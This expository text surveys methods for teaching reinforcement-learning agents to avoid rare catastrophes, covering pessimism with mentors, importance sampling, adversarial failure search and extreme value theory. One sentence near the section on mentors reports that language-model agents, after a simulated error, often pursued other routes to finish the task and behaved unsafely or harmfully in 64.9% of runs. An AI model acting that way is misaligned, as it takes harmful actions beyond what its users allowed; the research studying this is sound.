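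This kind of exploration is harmless on a written maths problem, because a strange answer does no lasting damage. But mistakes can be irreversible when the model controls tools that delete files or send messages. If training doesn't record the harm, a rare destructive command could earn the same bonus as a rare useful one.

*CDE* limits this incentive by capping the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward, so the bonus cannot turn a penalised response into a rewarded one. But if the cap is a quarter and a destructive command completes the task for a reward of 1 without a penalty, the total could reach 1.25. That is more than the model would get for completing the task in a familiar, safe way.

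Reducing the bonus during training would remove this advantage. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can make a bonus decay over time and that a permanent one may bias the trained policy. Without the bonus, the destructive command and the safe method would both earn 1, so the reward would still not favor the safe method.

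## Pessimism and asking for help

A pessimistic agent, unlike an optimistic one, assumes that an untested action is as bad as the evidence allows, so it can avoid a harm it has never experienced. But it also avoids untested actions that are harmless or useful. Designers therefore often pair pessimism with a mentor, which is a person or policy that the agent can ask what to do.

### Known risks and unknown probabilities

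A pessimistic agent allows for the possibility that its estimates of how likely bad outcomes are may be wrong. The risk-averse agents described in earlier sections give extra weight to bad outcomes but treat those estimates as correct.

After 1,000 uneventful trips by the shortcut, a learner's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is zero, and risk aversion cannot make up for that. A pessimistic learner instead uses the upper bound given by the rule of three, 3 in 1,000. If the designer has told it to count a catastrophe as a loss of 50,000, it takes the safe route. Its harm weight is then 1.5 million, which is thirty times too high, but the weight falls with more uneventful trips.

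*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of caution. Its agent uses a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves plausible. The agent ranks options by their conditional value at risk (the average over the worst fraction of outcomes) under the worst distribution in the set.

In one test, an agent used a fixed set of observations to plan a drive across a grid. The short road took 8 steps and crossed three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. A safe detour took 26 steps. The agent had 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazard cell.

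| Agent | No crash in the data for the short road | Crash risk well known |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, risk-neutral | Short road | Short road |
| Best estimate, risk-averse | Short road | Detour |
| Credal set, risk-averse | Detour | Detour |

Eight observations of a hazard cell include no crash 43% of the time, and the risk-averse agent with a single estimate then treats the cell as harmless. The agent with a credal set never crashed, however few observations it had. Its set included every crash probability that explained the data at least 15% as well as the best-fitting one. For a cell with no observed crashes, the highest such probability is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

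The two risk-averse agents had the same attitude to risk, so the difference between them must come from the credal set. But the test doesn't measure whether an agent gives harm its proper weight. An agent that crashed lost only 8 points and the chance to earn 40 at the goal, so the short road had the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14. A risk-neutral agent with perfect knowledge would have taken the short road too.

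Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated hospital, where sending a patient with sepsis home carried the largest loss. They varied how many septic patients with unusual symptoms the training data included. A model trained to minimise its worst losses avoided disasters if the data included some of these patients, but did as badly as a risk-neutral model if the data included none. The credal method's average loss in the worst cases hardly changed, at 6.9 with no such patients and 6.4 with 120. With about six, its average loss over all patients was 1.97, compared with 1.63 for the risk-neutral model.

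### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The driving agent knew in advance that a cell might cause a crash and what a crash would cost. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can avoid harms nobody has described to it. It considers a vast collection of world models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from any sequence of actions. It begins with some degree of belief in each model and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then chooses a policy in three steps:

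1. It takes the models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
2. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of these models predicts.
3. It selects the policy whose lowest expected return is highest.

Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which the shortcut is harmless, 8% to one in which it causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 trips, and 2% to one in which it causes one on every trip. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the harmless model, values the shortcut at 1 and takes it. With β = 0.95, it also considers the 1-in-10,000 model, which lowers the shortcut's worst value to −4, so the agent takes the safe route.

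Before each action, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose it. The agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible, because every option might then be disastrous.

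Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The argument uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero forever. The agent's experience fits both worlds equally well, so its belief in the imaginary world stays at a fixed fraction of its belief in the real one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world is always among the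 models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. This reverses the reasoning of the "Try Everything" lemma from the previous section, in which an imaginary world that became perfect on the next try forced the agent to make that try.

The probability that the protection fails is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model, and c is the imaginary world's probability divided by the true world's. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, even β = 0.9999 guarantees nothing. Limiting the probability of failure to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent becomes more confident in the true model. If this raised w to 50%, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

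The result is attractive largely because the designer does not have to describe the event. But if the agent's initial beliefs favour simple models, as is usual, c is smaller for events that take longer to describe, so any given β protects only against events with simple enough descriptions. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent will probably not cause a simple, beneficial event until the mentor has done so.

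The agent is an idealisation. Cohen and Hutter have a tractable algorithm for it only when the collection of models is very simple, and their proofs assume that the true world is in the collection. Their performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how often it asks for help before then.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues this line of work with an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a catastrophic event with a simple description occurs. The mentor can then shut the agent down. This would be too late to prevent an irreparable harm, unless the event is an early sign of it. This agent is not computable either.

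### Why total regret must go to zero

Plaut and colleagues, who criticize standard regret guarantees (see the previous section), avoid reasoning about whole world models. Their agent sees a new input on each round and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality people learn whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

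The agent aims to maximize the product of the payoffs because this product is its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's.

The usual aim, an average regret that falls to zero, does not ensure that an agent avoids catastrophe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Its average risk is 1 in 100,000 per round, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 1 in 23,000. If the run is a hundred times longer and the agent makes ten times as many mistakes, its average risk falls to 1 in a million per round, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to almost zero.

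Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the planned length of the run increases. Risk still accumulates within a run, but the agent is given the length in advance and can set stricter rules for a longer run, so the total regret is smaller.

### Asking too rarely

Without further assumptions, an agent that gradually stops asking for help cannot reach this goal. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of rounds on which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

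Their proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose an action in another. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the number of rounds grows even faster than the number of sections.

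For example, an agent might ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with 10,000 sections. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of those sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If a wrong guess has a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe at the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges, the average risk is 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

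This is a worst case, and few real tasks have thousands of unrelated correct answers. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can succeed under two conditions that limit the task's complexity.

The first condition, local generalisation, is that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. The negative result holds even under this condition, so avoiding it requires another.

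The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be learnable by the usual standards of learning theory. One such standard is that the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A finite VC dimension is enough here if the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated in a few places. Requiring a finite VC dimension rules out the sections in the proof, because the number of sections grows without limit and the VC dimension grows with it.

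The algorithm for this setting keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's, so the actions it proposes are seldom wrong. It also queries the mentor before taking a proposed action unless the mentor took that same action when queried in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm each mistake can do. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the fraction of rounds with a query go to zero.

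### Learning a task when mistakes are permanent

The 2024 model only requires the agent to avoid catastrophe, which it could often do by doing nothing. The model also judges the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it does not count the worse situations the agent's own actions may lead to. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both limitations. Its agent has to earn reward in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment.

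They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One untested action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and another to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that chooses wrongly still counts as asymptotically optimal, because it does as well as any agent could from Hell. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes all the reward lost to the mistake.

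They prove that, under assumptions much like those of the earlier paper, the average reward shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help both go to zero. The proof builds on the result about avoiding catastrophe. An irreversible mistake can eliminate the agent's reward on every remaining step, so in a run of a million steps, a 1% chance of such a mistake can reduce total reward by up to 10,000 steps' worth on average. The average shortfall per step can therefore go to zero only if the total chance of such a mistake does.

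### The mentor, the time to ask and the measure of similarity

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. If the mentor would take the shortcut, an agent that also takes it has no regret, even though both will probably cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has none. A human mentor who has learned only from experience could easily be less safe than that, because people in the experiments described earlier tended to choose as if rare losses hardly mattered.

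A mentor still has one advantage over an overseer who blocks actions uninvited. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would not recognise a sequence of actions as leading to disaster may still be very unlikely to carry it out. A mentor who always drives on the main road can keep an agent off the shortcut without knowing that the shortcut is dangerous. This advantage shrinks when the agent has already created a situation the mentor would never have entered. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* raises a similar concern, that a mentor who takes over from an agent may be unable to stop a successor to that agent.

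The mathematical models also assume that the answer arrives before the agent acts. A surgical robot can often pause while a surgeon decides, but a car about to hit something can't. The car would have to ask earlier, when the danger is harder to recognise, and so would ask more often. The agent must also be designed to ask. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents often respond to an ordinary error by exploring other ways to finish the task, and that they behaved unsafely or harmfully in 64.9% of the runs with a simulated error.

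The measure of similarity is probably the weakest assumption, because it determines when the agent asks for help. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The two usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Their algorithm needs exact distances between situations, although the agent does not need to know why situations are similar. They compare having these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

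Safe training examples cannot settle which new situations count as similar to them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) coins the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, the examples taught the system to be saferous as much as they taught it to be safe. For example, if the mentor approved a road only on dry days and the agent's measure of similarity ignores the weather, the agent will treat the road as familiar on the first icy day and won't ask for help.

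### The cost of paralysis

An agent can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which always planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. In Löhr and colleagues' hospital, applying the same cautious rule to cruder estimates of uncertainty sent nearly every patient to intensive care, at about three times the average cost of the credal method.

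Pessimism may not favour the safer option if the agent knows little about any of the options. In the driving task, the agent had 1,000 clean observations of each of the detour's 25 intermediate cells, which put the worst-case crash probability for the whole route at 4.6%. With 20 clean observations of every cell on the map, that figure would be 91% for the detour and 49% for the short road, which has only 7 intermediate cells. The agent would then judge the short road to be safer, although it is the more dangerous route.

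An agent with a mentor can ask for help instead of freezing, but it may need to ask a very large number of questions. In the 2025 result, that number grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent on a million-step run would ask for help on about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. The bound on the total risk also falls very slowly, and with ten dimensions, again ignoring constants, reaching 1% would take about 10⁴⁴ steps.

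These are upper bounds, so a practical agent might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it does not have to learn about every kind of situation by asking.

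## Making rare catastrophes frequent in training

Giving the learner the experience it lacks is a more direct remedy than pessimism. A designer can make catastrophes far more frequent in a simulator than they are in the world, without hurting anyone. The learner then sees enough of them to estimate how much harm they do, but the training program has to correct for the inflated rate.

### Importance sampling on the shortcut

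The correction is importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one set of probabilities from samples that follow another. Each sample gets an importance weight:

weight = true probability of the outcome ÷ its probability in training

Suppose the designer raises the chance of a catastrophe on the shortcut from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Catastrophes are now 1,000 times too common, so each one gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 1/1,000. Uneventful trips are slightly too rare and get a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The average weighted reward is

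0.9 × 1.11 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 × (−49,999) ≈ 1 − 5 = −4

This is the shortcut's true value. Without the weights, the average would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−49,999) = −4,999. The table compares learners that each take 1,000 trips.

| Training | Average estimate | Typical spread between learners | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | −4 | 16 | 0 for 90.5% of learners |
| Raised rate, no weights | −4,999 | 474 | About 50 million |
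| Raised rate, with weights | −4 | 0.5 | About 50,000 |

The learner without weights overestimates the risk by a factor of 1,000. It makes the right choice here, but it would also refuse a shortcut with a reward of 1,000 and a true expected value of 995. The balanced batches in intrinsic fear inflated the risk in the same way.

With weights, even short training is usually enough to stop a learner from valuing the shortcut above zero. After 100 trips at the raised rate, only about 0.2% of learners still do, compared with 99% at the natural rate. The method reduces the number of trips needed, but not the number of simulated catastrophes. To bring the typical error down to 1, a learner needs about 250,000 trips at the natural rate and about 235 at the raised rate, and it experiences about 25 catastrophes either way.

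Importance sampling also helps with the recency problem. At a step size of 0.01, a weighted catastrophe lowers the estimate by about half a unit instead of 500, and the estimate usually stays within about 1 of −4.

The designer must know the true probability of a catastrophe to set the weights, and anyone who also knows how much harm it would do can calculate the −4 in this example by hand. The method is more useful in long tasks, where a designer may know how often a part fails but not how much harm a failure would do in each of thousands of situations.

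### Learning which rate to use

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed the idea for such tasks. They consider events that strike at random whatever the agent does at that moment, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their simulator has a single control, the probability of the rare event. The algorithm starts by making the event happen half the time, then adjusts the rate towards the event's share of the total value:

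training rate = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

T is the part of the value estimate that comes from rare events, and U is the part that comes from everything else. On the shortcut, T is about −5 and U is about 1, so the rate would settle near 5 in 6. Reducing the typical error to 1 would then take only about 20 trips.

Frank and colleagues first tested this on small random tasks with a rare event of probability 0.001. Their algorithm estimated the values better than an ordinary learner, even though the ordinary learner took 2,300 steps for every step of theirs. They then simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities. A simple policy built the network as a tree, so a single broken link cut some cities off. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised the rate to about once in 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, while the ordinary learner's fluctuated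 widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

That work only estimated the value of a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to Q-learning, which also improves the policy. Their agent decides which of many small servers should run a mobile user's software, and where to keep a backup in case a server fails. It trains in a simulator with extra failures and then works at the natural failure rate. They prove that the learned policy approaches the best one for the natural rate, and their simulations show lower costs when servers fail.

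Both methods require the designer to know in advance which event matters. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) relaxed this requirement in *OFFER*. Their program can vary several simulator settings and learns the values that make the policy's updates least noisy. They tested it on mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and every penalty was 1,000 times larger.

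An ordinary policy-gradient learner improved on the normal episodes but made almost no progress overall, because the rare episodes accounted for nearly all of the expected penalty. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes in training to about 80% and learned to handle them, although it learned the normal ones more slowly. In another version, the rare event happened only when two settings were both on, and OFFER learned this too. The designer still had to build the event and its penalty into the simulator.

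### When the weights multiply

The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step, so it can become extreme when the run is long. If a run has 100 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hazard, and the designer raises that chance to 1 in 10, a typical training run contains ten hazards and has a weight of about 10⁻²⁶. A run without hazards has a weight of about 37,000 but occurs only once in about 38,000 runs. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on runs that the learner will probably never encounter.

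*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes this problem and reduces it by shrinking the differences between weights while the program learns where to sample. Raising the hazard rate by a smaller amount also reduces it. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, about a tenth of the runs contain a hazard, and the weights are about 1.09 for a run with none and 0.11 for a run with one. Algorithms that update their estimates one step at a time, such as Q-learning, can use only the weight of the step being updated.

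### Searching for failures

Designers often don't know what makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose accidents on the shortcut happen only on icy mornings, which occur 1 day in 1,000, and 1 icy trip in 10 ends in an accident. The overall risk is still 1 in 10,000, but a tester who tried only icy mornings would find an accident within about ten trips.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built a program that looks for such conditions. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The program could choose the shape of the track or the body's starting posture, but it could not control what happened afterwards. It works as follows:

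1. While the agent trains, the program records each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. The program draws many random starting conditions and selects the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. It runs the trained agent from there, and repeats the last two steps until the agent fails.

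The early records are essential because a trained humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to train a predictor, but its earlier versions fell often. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a first failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
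| Driving: first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. Training took fewer than 300,000, so a random test with as many episodes could have missed the problem.

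Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a designer could not have told which of the 36 was safest. The agent selected using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

To estimate a failure rate, the program samples starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted failure probability, so a condition predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure gets ten times as many tests. Importance weights then correct for the uneven sampling. If the program underestimates how dangerous a condition is, the estimated failure rate becomes noisier but is still right on average, provided every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being sampled.

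Another strategy was to retest each agent on the starting conditions that had made it fail in training. This usually worked better than random testing. However, one humanoid passed all of these tests and could still fall from other postures, so an agent can learn to handle every recorded failure without becoming safe.

Uesato and colleagues suggest putting the failures they find back into training. Their search relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, so it could miss a danger that appears only once an agent becomes skilled. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that failure searches can end up finding only one type of failure, such as the most likely or the first found. They train several sampling policies together to cover more types.

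### The curse of rarity in automated driving

Car makers need estimates for much rarer events than a humanoid's fall. Corso and colleagues give the number of ordinary samples needed to estimate a small probability p with a relative error e as approximately

N = 1/(p × e²)

Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion random samples. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of billions of miles.

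Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated vehicles, call the wider problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous moments are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. This makes it hard both to train a system to handle them and to test it. Collecting more data helps only slowly, because nearly all the new data are uneventful too.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a method called dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated vehicles around the car being tested to make the dangerous manoeuvres that would reveal its weaknesses. Most moments in a drive carry no risk of a crash, and learning from them mainly adds noise, so the method deletes them from the training data and joins the critical moments together. During testing, the surrounding vehicles drive normally until a critical moment, then become more aggressive. Importance weights correct the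 resulting crash rate for this added aggression.

Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and report that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the approach works outside pure simulation. But the method trains the surrounding traffic to test the car, rather than training the car to drive more safely. It also needs a rule for recognising critical moments, and if the rule misses a type of danger, the method discards the data that shows it.

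Xu and colleagues also let an adversary influence the environment throughout a run instead of only choosing how it starts. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while the adversary controlled a patch of lava. The agent's true failure rate was about 0.004. Ordinary testing took 19,306 episodes to reach a stable estimate, while their method took 552. The number of steps fell by a smaller factor, from about 78,300 to 8,900, because the adversarial episodes were longer.

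### Bandits with catastrophes

In the essay "Learning with catastrophes", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once, so good average performance is not enough. One remedy he discusses is to have an adversary look for situations in which a learner would cause a catastrophe, then train the learner on them.

Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, proposed a mathematical version of the problem. A learner must choose one of several ready-made policies, the arms of a bandit problem. During an exploration phase, it may choose catastrophic arms because the consequences are only simulated or evaluated by an overseer. It then commits to one arm for real use. The learner has a guess about which situations lead to catastrophes. In each trial, it can measure an arm's reward in an ordinary situation and its risk in a situation drawn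 from the guess, with an importance weight on the penalty.

Taylor's method also caps the weighted penalty, because the learner only has to recognise that an arm is unacceptable. The cap is a × (b + ε), where b is the highest reward and ε is the shortfall the learner will tolerate. The value a is the largest factor by which the guess may understate any catastrophic situation's share of the catastrophes. If b and ε are both 1 and a is 10, the cap is 10 × (1 + 1) = 20.

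Suppose the shortcut has one catastrophic situation, with a probability of 1 in 10 under the guess. Its weighted penalty would be 50,000/1,000 = 50, but the cap reduces it to 20. The shortcut's estimated value is then 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, so the learner chooses the safe route. The learner's harm weight is 20,000, which is too low but still enough for the right choice.

The cap matters because the number of trials a standard bandit algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of payoffs, and the cap shrinks this range from about 50,000 to 21. This comparison overstates the benefit, since an algorithm that measured how much payoffs actually vary would need far fewer trials even without the cap. The proof also assumes that at least one arm never causes a catastrophe. Its most demanding assumption is probably that the guess covers every catastrophic situation for every arm. If the guess omits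 one, no finite value of a is large enough.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

If catastrophes remain rare in training, a designer can still have the learner maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of its worst few per cent of outcomes. Catastrophes make up a hundredth of the worst 1% of trips on the shortcut, so the true CVaR at that level is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49,999) = −499

An agent with this objective would take the shortcut only for a gain of more than 500, so its harm weight would be 5 million.

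A learner has to estimate this figure from its own trips. If it has taken 1,000, the worst 1% are the ten worst trips. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 1,000 was a catastrophe, in which case all ten returned 1, the estimated CVaR is also 1, and the learner takes the shortcut. If one was a catastrophe, the estimate is −4,999, about ten times the true figure. Using a smaller fraction of trips makes the estimate less reliable, because the worst 0.1% of 1,000 trips is a single trip.

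A policy-gradient learner with this objective learns only from the worst 1% of runs. If those runs include no catastrophe, nothing in them favours the safe route. Importance sampling can add catastrophes to them, and the two methods work together if the program uses the importance weights to decide which outcomes belong to the worst 1%.

### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory estimates the worst outcomes from moderately bad ones, which are more common. Its main result here is that, for many distributions, losses above a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

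(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ (sigma) sets the scale, and ξ (xi) determines how slowly the probability of very large losses falls. A program chooses a threshold, fits the two numbers to the losses above it and calculates the CVaR from the curve. A low threshold provides more data, but the curve may fit badly, while a high one leaves few losses to fit.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 1% of trips lose more than 100 units and σ is 50. The probability of losing more than 5,000 is then about 1 in a million if ξ is 0.4, but about 1 in 370 million if ξ is 0.2. When ξ is estimated from 100 losses above the threshold, an error of 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

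Somavaji NS and colleagues prove that fitting this curve reduces the noise in estimates of extreme returns. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, made the approach practical for large neural networks. An earlier method changed each parameter slightly and recalculated the risk each time, while theirs calculates the effect of all the parameters at once.

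Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested it on hedging, in which the seller of a financial option holds some of the underlying shares to offset a possible loss. The share price started at 100 and the option gave its buyer the right to buy a share at 140, so the seller's main danger was a sudden upward jump in the price. They trained two identical neural networks to adjust the number of shares once a day for 63 days and minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. For one network they estimated this average directly from the sample, and for the other they used extreme value theory.

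| Loss after hedging | Direct estimate | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100,000 ordinary price paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Average over 3,000 extreme price paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest loss, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were those on which the option's payoff was in its highest 0.1%. On these paths, using extreme value theory reduced the average loss by more than 40%, without worsening average performance on ordinary paths. The advantage also held for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result does not imply a similar reduction in overall risk. Since extreme paths are 1 in 1,000, their contribution to the average loss across all paths fell by only about 0.007.

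The networks' training data also included extreme events. Prices jumped on about 1 path in 40, and even the smallest training set should have contained about 50 paths as extreme as those in the test. The experiment is good evidence that extreme value theory helps learners make better use of a few disasters, but it provides little evidence about learners trained on none.

The shortcut has no moderate losses to extrapolate from, and the same may be true of many real catastrophes. A bridge may sag a little more under each extra tonne, but the sagging can't be used to estimate the loss from a collapse, because the collapse involves a different mechanism.

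### What the designer must already know

Each of these methods replaces missing experience with something the designer must supply. Importance sampling needs both a simulator that can produce the catastrophe and a good estimate of its true probability. If the real risk on the shortcut were 1 in 1,000, its value would be −49, but a learner using weights based on 1 in 10,000 would still learn a value of −4. Longer training would not reveal the mistake, because the simulator produces catastrophes at whatever rate the designer chose.

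The simulator must also record the full loss from a crash. If each crash takes away only 100 units of future reward, the agent will learn a precise estimate of that 100-unit loss, even if the real harm is greater.

Searching for failures does not require knowing where the danger lies, but it does require a test that can detect a failure. Extreme value theory can be used without a simulator if there are enough real losses of moderate size and the worst losses continue the same pattern. None of these methods helps with a type of harm that the simulator leaves out, the failure test does not detect and smaller losses do not foreshadow. For example, a tanker-driving agent could experience a million crashes in a simulator that models collisions but not leaks, and any caution about leaks would have to carry over from what it had learned about crashing.

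## Whether caution learned from small harms extends to catastrophes

Most learners encounter small harms in training, such as dents and lost points, but no catastrophes. Designers hope they will treat a catastrophe as a much larger harm of the same kind, but rewards alone can't ensure this.

### The underdetermination argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Reward training adjusts an agent's valuations only through outcomes that vary in training.
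2. Catastrophes do not occur in training.
3. Reward training therefore leaves the agent's harm weight for catastrophes unset.
4. Something else fixes that weight, and nothing guarantees that it is high enough.

The outcomes have to vary because a harm that follows every action equally teaches the agent nothing about which action to choose. In REINFORCE, such a harm c lowers every return by c. On average, this changes the update by

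−αc Σₐ π(a|S, θ) ∇ ln π(a|S, θ) = −αc ∇ Σₐ π(a|S, θ) = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding the same amount to every return therefore doesn't change the expected policy gradient. A catastrophe that never happens in training is the simplest case, because it adds zero to every return.

Suppose two agents have trained on trades in which the largest possible loss was 100. The proportional agent counts every loss at its full size. The capped agent does the same up to 100, but counts any larger loss as 100.

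| Trade | Value to the proportional agent | Value to the capped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, with a 1-in-10 chance of losing 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain 1, with a 1-in-10 chance of losing 20 | −1 | −1 |
| Gain 1, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The shortcut: gain 1, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000 | −4 | 0.99 |

The two agents make the same choices in training and earn the same reward, so training cannot select one over the other. They differ only on the shortcut, where their harm weights are 50,000 and 100. An agent that refused any risk of a loss above 100 would also have earned the same reward, and so would one that counted a catastrophe as a gain. All of these agents would behave the same in further tests with losses up to 100. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

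### What small harms can teach

The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion that training without catastrophes leaves their weight unset. That is true for an agent that stores its values in a table, but in a neural network, training on small harms also changes the estimates for large ones. If a network values damage x at −kx and learns from small accidents that k = 1, it will value a damage of 50,000 correctly without having trained on one.

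But training has not tested that estimate against actual rewards. Another network might value damage x at −5,000 × (1 − e^(−x/5,000)). At a damage of 100, its estimate is −99, which is 1% off the true value of −100, and training might never correct an error that small. At a damage of 50,000, its estimate is about −5,000, a tenth of the real harm, and it takes the shortcut. So reward training can influence how much weight a network gives to catastrophes without ensuring that the weight is right.

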